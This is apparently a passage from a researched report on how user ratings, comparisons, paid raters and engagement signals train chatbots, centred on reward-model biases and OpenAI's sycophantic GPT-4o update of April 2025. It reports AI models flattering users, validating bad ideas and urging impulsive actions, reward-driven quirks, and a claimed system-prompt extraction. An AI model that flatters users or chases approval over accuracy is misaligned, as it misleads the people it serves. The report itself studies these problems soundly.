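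The comparison does not prove that users preferred the harmful answers. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. People discussing something emotional might give more thumbs-up whatever the chatbot says. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area, so the topic alone is unlikely to explain it, but people can also be more or less emotional within a subject.

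The mix of people who rate may also have changed. Potentially disempowering conversations became more common in the rated sample over the year, and the researchers could not determine why. One possible explanation they give is that better models make fewer basic mistakes, so fewer people leave ratings to complain about them, and emotional conversations make up a larger share of the ratings. In that case, a company that retrained on its latest ratings would give such conversations more weight, even if people were having them no more often than before.

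Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model, a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, would encourage disempowerment. They used 360 artificial prompts, chosen because they tended to draw out disempowering answers, and generated 32 answers to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The preference model then picked the best answer from increasingly large sets, which imitates increasingly strong training pressure. The share of disempowering answers among its picks stayed roughly level as the sets grew, whereas it should have risen if the model had the same tendency as the thumbs data.

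The result is only partly reassuring, since the preference model did little to discourage those answers either. The AI grader that labelled them also sometimes classified the same advice differently because one version added a phrase like "but you know best", so the test could have missed a small effect.

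## What do people reward when they compare two answers?

Comparisons avoid some of the problems with thumbs and hearts, because the user sees an alternative answer to the same prompt. Companies get comparisons from users, who choose between answers to their own questions, and from paid raters, who follow written guidelines.

### Millions of choices a day

ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal story *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that OpenAI relied heavily on these choices when it trained GPT-4o. ChatGPT showed such comparisons millions of times a day. People involved in the training told the reporters that the company called the approach "local user preference optimization", or LUPO.

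If users made two million choices a day, ChatGPT would collect 33,000, the number of prompts behind InstructGPT's comparisons, in less than half an hour. With a million choices, random error would rarely move a result by more than 0.1 percentage points, so OpenAI could detect even a 51% to 49% preference for a phrase. It could then train on that preference whether or not the phrase made answers better.

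According to Schechner and colleagues, early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on user signals improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning, but did very well when OpenAI tried them anonymously on the leaderboard now called Arena, where visitors vote between two unnamed models. The approach also raised the number of people using ChatGPT each day, an increase that one person who worked on the model called "a 'wow' bump". This fits Lambert's view that training on preferences mostly improves style. But the evidence comes from insiders, and unlike Meta's experiment with hearts, it doesn't compare models that differed only in the weight of the user signal.

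Some staff warned against overusing the signals, and the Journal linked them to GPT-4o's sycophancy, its tendency to flatter users and agree with them too much. OpenAI nevertheless returned to them in early December 2025, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" over competition from Google. He told staff to pause side projects such as the video generator Sora for eight weeks and improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Schechner and colleagues reported that Altman thought the company had mitigated the worst effects of the approach and could enjoy its benefits. The quoted phrase could cover thumbs ratings as well as comparisons, and "better use" could mean filtering the signals more carefully or giving them more weight.

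How a product presents the two answers also affects the data. In *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data*, a post on OpenAI's forum, one ChatGPT user complained that the side-by-side boxes cut off the edges of complex answers, interrupted work and left no room for a comment. This is one person's experience, but someone who can't comfortably read two long answers may well choose the one that looks better at a glance.

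The data company Scale AI runs similar comparisons in its own chat application. To reduce another distortion, it lets users skip a comparison only before they see the answers, according to its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*. If they could skip afterwards, they would probably skip many pairs that were long or hard to judge, and easy choices would be overrepresented in the data.

### What paid raters are told to look for

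A paid rater judges answers to somebody else's question. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the news site 404 Media, described how hundreds of contractors do this for OpenAI using real ChatGPT conversations. The contractor reads the user's prompt, sometimes with a summary of what ChatGPT has stored about that person, writes down what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of answers. If the ratings put four answers in order, OpenAI gets six pairwise comparisons from one task.

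One guide calls for answers that reflect the user's intent, help accurately, and have a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". The documents also show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to avoid presenting itself as human. A user who enjoys a compliment may choose the answer that contains it, while a rater following the guide should mark that answer down. Raters can therefore counteract a bias in users' choices if OpenAI gives their judgments enough weight. But they have to guess what the user wanted, and their personal taste can affect what they consider "appropriately warm".

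Raters often disagree. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT reported that its raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, while random choices would produce 50% agreement. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong. If one answer in each pair really is better and all raters are equally good at spotting it, 73% agreement means each rater is right about 84% of the time. A majority vote among three such raters would be right about 93% of the time.

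That calculation treats disagreement as noise. But if two raters disagree because one likes bullet points and the other likes prose, neither has made a mistake, and a vote imposes the majority's taste. Raters can also agree and be wrong, as when a confident tone leads all three to choose the same wrong answer.

Working conditions can also make ratings noisier. One rater at GlobalLogic, a contractor that rates the output of Google's AI products, told the Guardian of having to complete dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes. Checking every claim in two long answers on an unfamiliar subject can take longer than that, whereas tone and layout are obvious straight away.

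### When raters use AI

Some of OpenAI's raters have used a chatbot to do their work. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, which can involve more than ten thousand people. Two said that contractors had lost their jobs for using AI. One said this happened "all the time", and another admitted to doing it and shared what appeared to be the termination letter. Mercor, which had hired two of the three, said its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

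Reviewers on OpenAI's projects check other contractors' work. According to an internal document, they should not use AI detection software, which is unreliable, or tell contractors why they are under suspicion. To spot chatbot use, reviewers look for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI and work finished implausibly fast. Most of these clues come from written critiques. When a contractor only chooses between two answers, speed may be the only clue that a chatbot made the choice.

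Cox also interviewed a contractor who had worked for various AI companies and who either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst. A few such raters do limited damage. Suppose honest raters prefer answer A 80% of the time. If one rater in ten chooses at random, the figure falls to 77%, and if one in ten always reverses their honest choice, it falls to 74%. A clear majority still prefers A, so the reward model learns the same preference a little less strongly.

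Raters who use AI can do more harm because chatbots consistently pick the same kinds of answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that language models acting as judges chose vague and sycophantic answers more often than people did. Suppose honest raters are evenly split between a vague answer and a specific one, and a tenth of all raters use a chatbot that always picks the vague one. The vague answer then wins 55% of the time, and hiring more raters will not change that if the same share of them cheat. Nobody has published an estimate of how much of OpenAI's data this affects. The firings show that some raters use AI, but they are little evidence of how often reviewers miss it.

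### Separating style from substance

Some features help answers win comparisons without making them better. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues found that people's preferred answers tended to be longer, which trains reward models to score longer answers higher. That same year, Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people would prefer. Zhang and colleagues studied lists and emojis in 2024. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews much of this literature and cites evidence that reinforcement learning can turn a slight preference for length in the data into a much larger one in the model.

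Each of those studies tested for a preference that researchers already suspected. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) wanted to find preferences that nobody had thought to look for. They analysed seven public datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding.

The researchers first converted each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one answer's numbers from the other's. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks complicated data into a few recognisable parts, to find 32 features in each dataset that described how paired answers differed. On average, only four of the 32 applied to each pair. The researchers used GPT-5 to describe each feature in words, such as "uses emojis", based on five strong examples. They then used a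 smaller model to test each description on 300 other pairs and discarded descriptions that did not fit.

Finally, Movva and colleagues estimated how each feature affected people's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + β × feature difference + γ × length difference)

Here σ is the same S-shaped curve that the Bradley–Terry formula uses to turn a score into a probability, and α is a constant. β measures the effect of the feature, and γ measures the effect of extra words. Estimating β and γ together matters because answers with headings tend to be longer. Without the length term, the estimated effect of headings would include any preference people have for long answers.

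The table lists some of the results. HH-RLHF is a dataset from Anthropic. For PRISM and Community Alignment, researchers asked people to start conversations about values. The Reddit data records which replies Reddit users preferred.

| Dataset | What the answer did | Change in win rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Used headings, lists or bold text | +19 |
| Arena | Refused the request | −31 |
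| Community Alignment | Used paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 |
| Community Alignment | Gave practical steps instead of advice about mindset | +17 |
| Community Alignment | Was optimistic and left out criticism | +12 |
| HH-RLHF | Expressed uncertainty or deflected the question | −14 |
| PRISM | Declined to give an opinion on a controversial subject | −14 |
| Reddit | Gave a definitive answer without qualifications | +8 |

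Each figure is the difference between an answer's win rate when it has the feature and its win rate when its rival has it. If two answers are otherwise evenly matched, a difference of 19 points means the formatted one wins about 60% of the time and the plain one about 40%. For Community Alignment, the answer in paragraphs would win only about 26% of the time. These effects are large given that length is already accounted for.

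The features account for much, but far from all, of what is predictable about people's choices. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.672 on average, while a reward model given the full text scored 0.766. Even the reward model made many mistakes, partly because people's choices are noisy. The features also matched some of the reasons people gave. In 60% of 5,000 Community Alignment comparisons with written explanations, at least one of the four active features appeared in the explanation, compared with 33% for four features chosen at random.

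Such a correlation doesn't prove that people chose answers because of their formatting, since stronger models may both format their answers more and give better advice. But if a company trains a reward model on the data, the model will learn to favour formatting either way.

In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability lost by 34 points, although three-quarters of the people choosing described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the conversations and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. People were reasonably rejecting off-topic answers, but a reward model could learn from their choices to mark down environmental advice even for someone who had asked for it.

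The results for uncertainty carry a similar risk. In HH-RLHF, people preferred direct advice to clarifying questions by seven points and disliked answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected. They were often right, since a chatbot that knows the answer should give it, but a model trained on these choices may learn to always sound certain.

### Different people, different answers

Preferences also depend on the setting and what people want from it. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Reddit users favoured replies that took a critical stance and emphasised harms, while the people in Community Alignment disliked them. The older finding that people reward agreement therefore doesn't hold everywhere. Someone who asks strangers on Reddit about a business plan may be more likely to want criticism than someone discussing their values with a chatbot.

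The strongest preference in the Arena data was against refusals. Movva and colleagues found that answers with high values of the refusal feature were correctly refusing harmful requests, and that the rival answer often contained unsafe material. Visitors overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, answers that went along with violent or illegal requests lost by 14 points. A company that mixes the two datasets trains its reward model on contradictory examples, and the outcome may depend on how many of each it includes.

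Comparisons also cannot teach a model about differences that are absent from the answers people see. PRISM and Community Alignment gave people the same instruction but produced the answers differently. PRISM used answers from 21 language models, so paired answers often differed in tone and in whether the model would discuss the subject. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers designed to express different values, so the pairs differed more in content and less in style.

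This limit also applies to ChatGPT's comparisons. If both answers begin by praising the user's question, the user's choice can't show that they would prefer no praise. If one answer has slightly more praise, users who like praise can push the next model toward more of it, and the pairs of answers that model writes will be more flattering to begin with.

### Does good formatting deserve to win?

A preference about style can be legitimate. Suppose someone asks how to reset a router and gets the same six steps as a numbered list and as a single paragraph. The list is more useful because it helps them find their place again after looking away to press a button. Statistical controls for style would wrongly discard this benefit along with any superficial appeal.

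*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tested whether reward models favour the same features in answers that people do. It took questions from Arena, altered answers to add one feature at a time, such as jargon or a more structured layout, and compared how often people and reward models preferred the altered versions. Reward models departed from human judgments most on vagueness and jargon, with a mismatch of more than 50%, compared with only about 15% for structure. Reward models that favour lists are therefore mostly reflecting what people like, while those that favour jargon have picked up a preference that people mostly do not share.

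People usually choose before trying the instructions, so it is harder to tell whether they are right to like lists. A better test would give each person one of the two versions and compare how many in each group got their router working.

Formatting was by far the most divisive feature in Community Alignment. People strongly favoured bullet points overall, but Movva and colleagues estimated that 18% of them preferred paragraphs. Training on everyone's choices together would make a chatbot worse for that minority. When the researchers let a model learn each person's taste in formatting from up to 16 conversations, its predictions of that person's choices improved by as much as 1.1%. The gain was small, but personalising formatting is also low-risk, because it is unlikely to trap people in an echo chamber the way learning their political opinions might.

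The best format also depends on the question. A numbered list suits instructions for setting up a router but looks odd in advice about whether to text an old friend. A reward model that had simply learned to favour lists would favour one in both cases. In May 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant as ChatGPT's default model. According to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026), the company said that when people asked for casual advice, the model avoided unnecessary follow-up questions and formatting that had made answers feel cluttered.

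### How developers correct a bias

The simplest correction for length is to subtract a penalty from the reward. Suppose a reward model gives a long answer 2.4 and a short one 2.0, and the long answer has 300 more words. A penalty of 0.2 per 100 extra words lowers the long answer's score to 1.8, so the short answer wins. This is an improvement if the extra words were padding, but not if they explained that two medicines are dangerous to take together.

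Newer reward models show signs of this problem. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on mathematics questions, whose answers the researchers could shorten or pad without making them wrong. An older type of reward model favoured long answers, but some of the best current ones had overcorrected and penalised length. The researchers wanted to make sure that a wrong answer could not beat a correct one just because of its length. This is a more sensible goal than making reward models ignore length altogether, because some questions need long answers.

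*Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting for a single feature, such as length, can strengthen other biases. If padding no longer raises the score, a model may gain more by agreeing with the user or sounding confident, and a developer who monitors only word count would think the problem had gone away.

Movva and colleagues instead changed the data. They found the Arena comparisons in which people had most clearly favoured an unsafe answer over a refusal, and reversed up to 1,000 of those choices. They trained a small reward model on the edited data and tested whether it could pick the best of several answers. Its accuracy on safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Its performance on mathematics and following instructions did not change significantly.

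Before the edit, the reward model was far worse than chance at recognising a safe answer, and altering a fairly small number of choices reversed that. But the edited model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong, and the researchers did not train a chatbot with it. The method also requires someone to decide which preferences are mistakes, which is easy when people vote for instructions on committing a crime but much harder when they vote for optimistic answers.

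Developers can avoid some guesswork by asking people for their reasons. OpenAI's CoVal dataset contains criteria that members of the public wrote and rated for particular prompts. One version keeps all the criteria, including those that conflict, and another keeps four compatible, highly rated ones per prompt. If someone writes that an answer should mention the risks of a medicine, a developer can reward that directly instead of relying on a reward model to learn it from people's choices. But people are not always good at explaining their choices, and few would say they picked an answer because it flattered them.

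A developer can find a quirk of style hard to remove even when it controls every reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The cause was a reward, unrelated to users' votes, for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76% of the datasets OpenAI audited, answers that mentioned the creatures tended to score higher on this reward than other answers to the same problem.

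Only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses used the Nerdy personality, but they contained two-thirds of its mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins at nearly 80 times the rate of other responses. The habit also spread to answers without that personality, where mentions increased during training at nearly the same relative rate as in Nerdy answers. OpenAI thinks that reusing model-written answers as training examples helped reinforce the habit, and it found many mentions of goblins in the examples used to train GPT-5.5.

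OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI also added an instruction not to mention goblins to the prompt of its coding assistant, Codex. Staff and users had noticed the problem because "goblin" is a strange word to find in an answer about software. A slight increase in agreement or reassurance would be much harder to notice, and many users would prefer answers that had it.

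## What went wrong with the GPT-4o update of April 2025?

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users so much that the company began withdrawing it four days into the rollout. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. An A/B test helped persuade the company to release the model, although some staff had noticed that something was wrong.

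### How OpenAI chose HH

The fullest account of the launch is *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers created many versions of the update with slightly different training recipes. OpenAI picked the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, then A/B tested them on some of its users.

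Four employees said that users preferred the responses of one candidate, known inside OpenAI as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. HH then went through what the company calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it behaves. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language.

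OpenAI released HH anyway, starting on 24 April and finishing the next day. Users soon began to test how far its praise would go. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Another asked whether they were one of the smartest, kindest and most moral people ever to live, and ChatGPT answered that they might be closer to that than they realised, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima. OpenAI said that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

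By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw HH. It began the rollback on Monday 28 April, and the process took about 24 hours.

OpenAI replaced the April update, called HH, with GG, a version from late March that was also too flattering. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT sycophantic and annoying. OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. In March, users had begun sending OpenAI strange emails about their conversations, and the harmful conversations continued through the summer, so HH's few days of general use cannot explain most of the harm.

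### What the thumbs reward may have done

OpenAI attributed HH's behaviour to several changes that had looked beneficial when tested separately, including the new thumbs reward, improvements to memory (which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations) and newer data. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write a frank answer or a flattering one, and the primary reward scores the flattering answer 0.5 points lower. If training reached its optimum with a drift penalty of strength β = 0.1, the model would give the flattering answer 0.7% of the time. Now suppose three changes each narrow the gap by 0.2 points. Any one of them alone would raise the share to about 5%, which a tester might overlook. All three together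 would put the flattering answer 0.1 points ahead, and the model would give it 73% of the time. Changes to memory and data do not act exactly like rewards, but their small effects can also add up.

The system prompt may also have contributed. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompts used before and after the rollback. According to him, the earlier prompt included instructions to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe". OpenAI has since said that system prompts affect a model's answers less than post-training does.

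Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite about the cause than OpenAI was. They report that teams at OpenAI examined what went into HH and found that the company had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI published its own explanation four days after it began the rollback, calling it an early assessment and saying that each change "may have played a part". The Times article appeared seven months later and could draw on whatever staff had learned since. The two accounts are compatible, since the feedback reward could have been the largest of several causes, but the article does not explain how the teams ruled out the others.

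Neither account includes an experiment that isolates the thumbs reward. The obvious test is to retrain HH with the same data and memory changes but without the thumbs reward, then compare the two versions. OpenAI tested the changes individually before combining them, so it must have some relevant results, but it has not published any. Meta's experiment with heart reactions is the closest public substitute. It shows that a reward of this kind can make a chatbot noticeably warmer, but not how much of HH's flattery came from the thumbs reward.

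OpenAI described the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an addition in the April update, but GG, the March version, was already too sycophantic. This suggests that the ratings were not the only cause. Users' side-by-side choices, which OpenAI had relied on heavily to train GPT-4o, could have contributed to the earlier problem.

### Why the checks did not stop it

OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec included a rule against it. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. The safety tests that could block an OpenAI release mostly dealt with malicious users. OpenAI also tested for made-up facts and deception, but used those results mainly to track progress. It had researchers studying emotional reliance and the tendency to mirror users, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

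Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode notes that, according to the Financial Times, OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing earlier that month. None of the existing tests measured sycophancy, so running them for longer would not have revealed the problem. More time might have allowed staff to finish the sycophancy tests they were already developing.

The A/B test was little help, because it counted thumbs ratings and OpenAI had trained HH partly to earn them. The remaining check was the expert testers, and the sources disagree about how clearly they identified the problem. OpenAI said that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, though some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and some said that the model "felt" slightly off. But three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel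 to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the channel was about sycophancy in GPT-4o generally, which OpenAI says it had been discussing as a risk for some time. If the channel was about HH, staff had identified sycophancy as a problem with the update before the launch.

There was a reasonable case for releasing HH. It had good test scores and a positive A/B result, and a company that held back every update its staff felt uneasy about would release very little. But users might well have preferred HH whether it was more useful or merely more flattering, so the A/B result could not show which it was.

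The expert testers' unease was more informative than the A/B test results. Suppose one candidate model in five is too flattering, and testers object to 60% of those and 10% of the rest. A candidate they object to then has a 60% chance of being too flattering. If flattering candidates are as likely to win an A/B test as the others, a win leaves that chance at 60%. OpenAI later called the release "the wrong call" and said it should have paid closer attention to its testers.

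### Why users in the A/B test liked it

Experiments on flattery help explain the A/B result. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their past with a chatbot. Half talked to a version that endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did, and half to a version that did not. As in an A/B test, each person used only one version.

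People rated the sycophantic version's responses about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They were also more convinced that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship. A company that measured only ratings and return visits would have chosen the sycophantic version and missed its effect on users' judgment.

People can also prefer an agreeable chatbot after trying alternatives. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled chatbots. One affirmed their views, one was neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the affirming one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely than others to say it understood them best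 and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

This preference may depend on the task. Cheng's and Ibrahim's participants discussed personal problems, where people may want support more than correction. Naveed and Fain, however, found no clear preference for flattery in policy discussions and email editing. After the rollback, OpenAI admitted that it had not focused on deeply personal advice, although this use of ChatGPT had grown over the previous year.

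Flattery is hard to detect in a single conversation. Someone with a serious business plan who is told it is promising cannot tell that ChatGPT would have praised almost any plan. So many people complained within days of the launch partly because users deliberately asked about terrible ideas and shared the results, which revealed a pattern that one person in an A/B test would probably not have looked for. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that some users who recognised the pattern no longer knew which of ChatGPT's answers to believe. This loss of trust came up in only about 1.3% of the discussions it analysed.

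ChatGPT also had 500 million weekly users, so if only one in a thousand had disliked HH enough to complain publicly, 500,000 people would have complained. In a test group of 10,000, the same rate would produce ten unhappy people, who would barely affect the average.

Most users may therefore still have preferred HH when OpenAI withdrew it. The company has not published satisfaction figures from the days after the launch. If most users did prefer it, the A/B test had measured their preferences correctly, and OpenAI's mistake was to treat those preferences as enough reason to release the model.

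In its first statement about the rollback, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, but that may not solve the problem. In a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that those who regularly discussed personal matters with a sycophantic chatbot felt increasingly understood by it. They also consistently found it more helpful than others found a neutral one. Yet by the end they were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group). A company that surveyed users about the chatbot after three weeks would still have favoured the sycophantic version. However, HH's flattery was unusually blatant, and people might have tired of it sooner.

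### Complaints that GPT-5 was cold

OpenAI trained its next major model, GPT-5, to be less sycophantic. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which describes the model's safety tests, OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test conversations, the main chat model scored 0.052 and the latest version of GPT-4o scored 0.145 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

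These are large improvements, but OpenAI does not say whether it used the same scoring method for training and testing. If it did, GPT-5 may partly have learned to avoid the forms of sycophancy that the method detects while keeping subtler ones that the method misses.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested that the new model was colder, and some felt they had lost a friend. Within days, Altman promised to keep GPT-4o available to paying users, writing on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*).

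People defended GPT-4o for reasons besides its flattery. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o campaign. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, 13% described practical dependence on it, such as work routines built around its particular behaviour, and some did both. In others, users objected to losing the choice of model, whichever one they preferred.

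A larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), sorted about 57,400 posts by theme. Roughly 15% were about people's experiences with GPT-4o, and a similar share about OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company. Bringing the model back could therefore satisfy several complaints, and the protest was poor evidence that users wanted more flattery. Campaign posts also do not show how many people shared these views.

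Public complaints helped persuade OpenAI to withdraw a flattering model in April and persuaded it to bring one back in August. Both times, the company responded to users who spoke up, who may have differed greatly from those who did not.

OpenAI also changed GPT-5 itself. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*, the company added phrases such as "Good question" and "Great start", and said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* pointed out that OpenAI had not explained how such praise differed from sycophancy. The difference presumably depends on whether the question really is good, so telling them apart requires judging the question as well as the wording of the reply.

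The pressure continued in October, when Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a target for daily users.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that feedback from GPT-4o's supporters had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users could now adjust the warmth and enthusiasm of ChatGPT's replies. The 0.1% figure probably understates interest in GPT-4o, because only paying users could select it, and they had to choose it from a submenu for every new chat.

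People briefed on the decision told the Journal that OpenAI officials had privately given another reason: they found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain and preferred to move users to safer alternatives. By then, a judge had consolidated 13 lawsuits against the company involving ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide or suffered mental breakdowns, including one who had killed another person. More than 20,000 people signed petitions over the retirement. OpenAI still retired the model from ChatGPT but kept it available through its API, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

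### What OpenAI promised and what it measured

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would consider problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good and the evidence was only qualitative. It promised to give vibe checks more weight, improve its A/B tests, add sycophancy tests to the launch process and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It had expected the April update to be subtle and had published little about it, so it also promised to announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

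Outsiders can see some of these changes. GPT-5's system card included sycophancy results, and users gained more control over ChatGPT's personality. It is much harder to tell whether a vibe check has since stopped a release, because companies rarely announce models they decide not to launch.

Later system cards shifted towards related risks. In October 2025, OpenAI published an addendum to GPT-5's card about its work with more than 170 mental health experts to improve responses to people in distress. The addendum introduced tests for signs of psychosis or mania and for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT. The table shows what OpenAI reported for GPT-5 and three later chat models in *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for its August update.

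| Model | Sycophancy score in the card's safety section | Emotional reliance test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 main chat model, August 2025 | 0.052, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o | Not yet introduced |
| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | None | Slightly worse than the October version of GPT-5 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | None | 96.5% of replies acceptable, compared with 98.7% for GPT-5.3 Instant |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | None | 96.1% acceptable, compared with 98.9% for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant |

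The percentages come from deliberately difficult simulated conversations, so they do not measure how often ordinary users receive bad replies. The declines for GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.6 Sol were not statistically significant, and OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tested those models with real users. GPT-5.1 Instant, which the company described as more conversational than its predecessor, also did slightly worse on emotional reliance in an early A/B test, but that result was uncertain too.

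The published scores for emotional reliance do not show whether a model is sycophantic, which was the fault that led OpenAI to withdraw the April 2025 update. A chatbot can praise a bad business plan without making anyone dependent on it. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy internally.

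## Do A/B tests and return rates train a model or only choose between models?

OpenAI's HH did well in its A/B test partly because users came back to it more often, but its weights were already fixed when the test began. A return rate can train a model only if a developer first turns it into a score for individual answers. Chai Research and Meta have both published attempts to train for engagement, but neither used return visits themselves as the score.

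### Why a return visit makes a poor reward

Retention is the share of users who come back after a set time. To measure it on day 30, a company has to keep the same users on one model for 30 days. That wait is far too long for reinforcement learning, which needs scores during training. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) called retention the measure that companies often want to improve, but one that is challenging and expensive to use.

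A return visit is also weak evidence about any one answer. When someone reads 60 answers in a month and then comes back, the company gets only one positive signal for all 60. Suppose one excellent answer raises the chance of returning from 20% to 20.1%. The company would need about 1.2 million users in each test group just to shrink the margin of error to the size of that difference.

People also come and go for reasons unrelated to the answers. A student may stop when term ends, or a subscriber may leave because a rival is cheaper. These influences largely cancel out in an A/B test, where both groups face the same holidays and competitors, but not when a developer labels one person's conversation a success because that person returned. Irvine and colleagues also found that delaying a chatbot's replies shortened conversations, by 3% for a one-second delay and 6% for a two-second delay.

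According to *CharacterFlywheel*, Meta could not optimise engagement directly because it is non-differentiable, meaning that no formula shows how a small change to the model's weights would affect it. That cannot be the whole obstacle, because reinforcement learning can use other non-differentiable rewards, such as whether a program passes its tests. Retention is harder to use because each figure describes a whole model and arrives weeks later, whereas tests give a result for each program within seconds.

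### Chai's shortcut

Chai's app lets people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. Irvine and colleagues used GPT-J there, a small open model that they had trained further on novels because training on ordinary dialogue made it bland. They wanted to increase retention using what users did within a single conversation.

In one study of a chatbot app, researchers collected 50 million partial conversations and trained reward models to predict what the user did after a reply. One model predicted whether the conversation continued, and another whether the user kept the reply instead of regenerating it. For each user message, GPT-J produced four replies and the app showed the one with the highest score. GPT-J's weights did not change, but users were in effect talking to a different chatbot.

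Each tenfold increase in the reward model's training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, which reached roughly 50% with 24 million examples. The team then assigned new users to different versions for 30 days. The table shows the changes relative to GPT-J without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
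| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of users normally remained on day 30, a 30% improvement would raise that to 13%.

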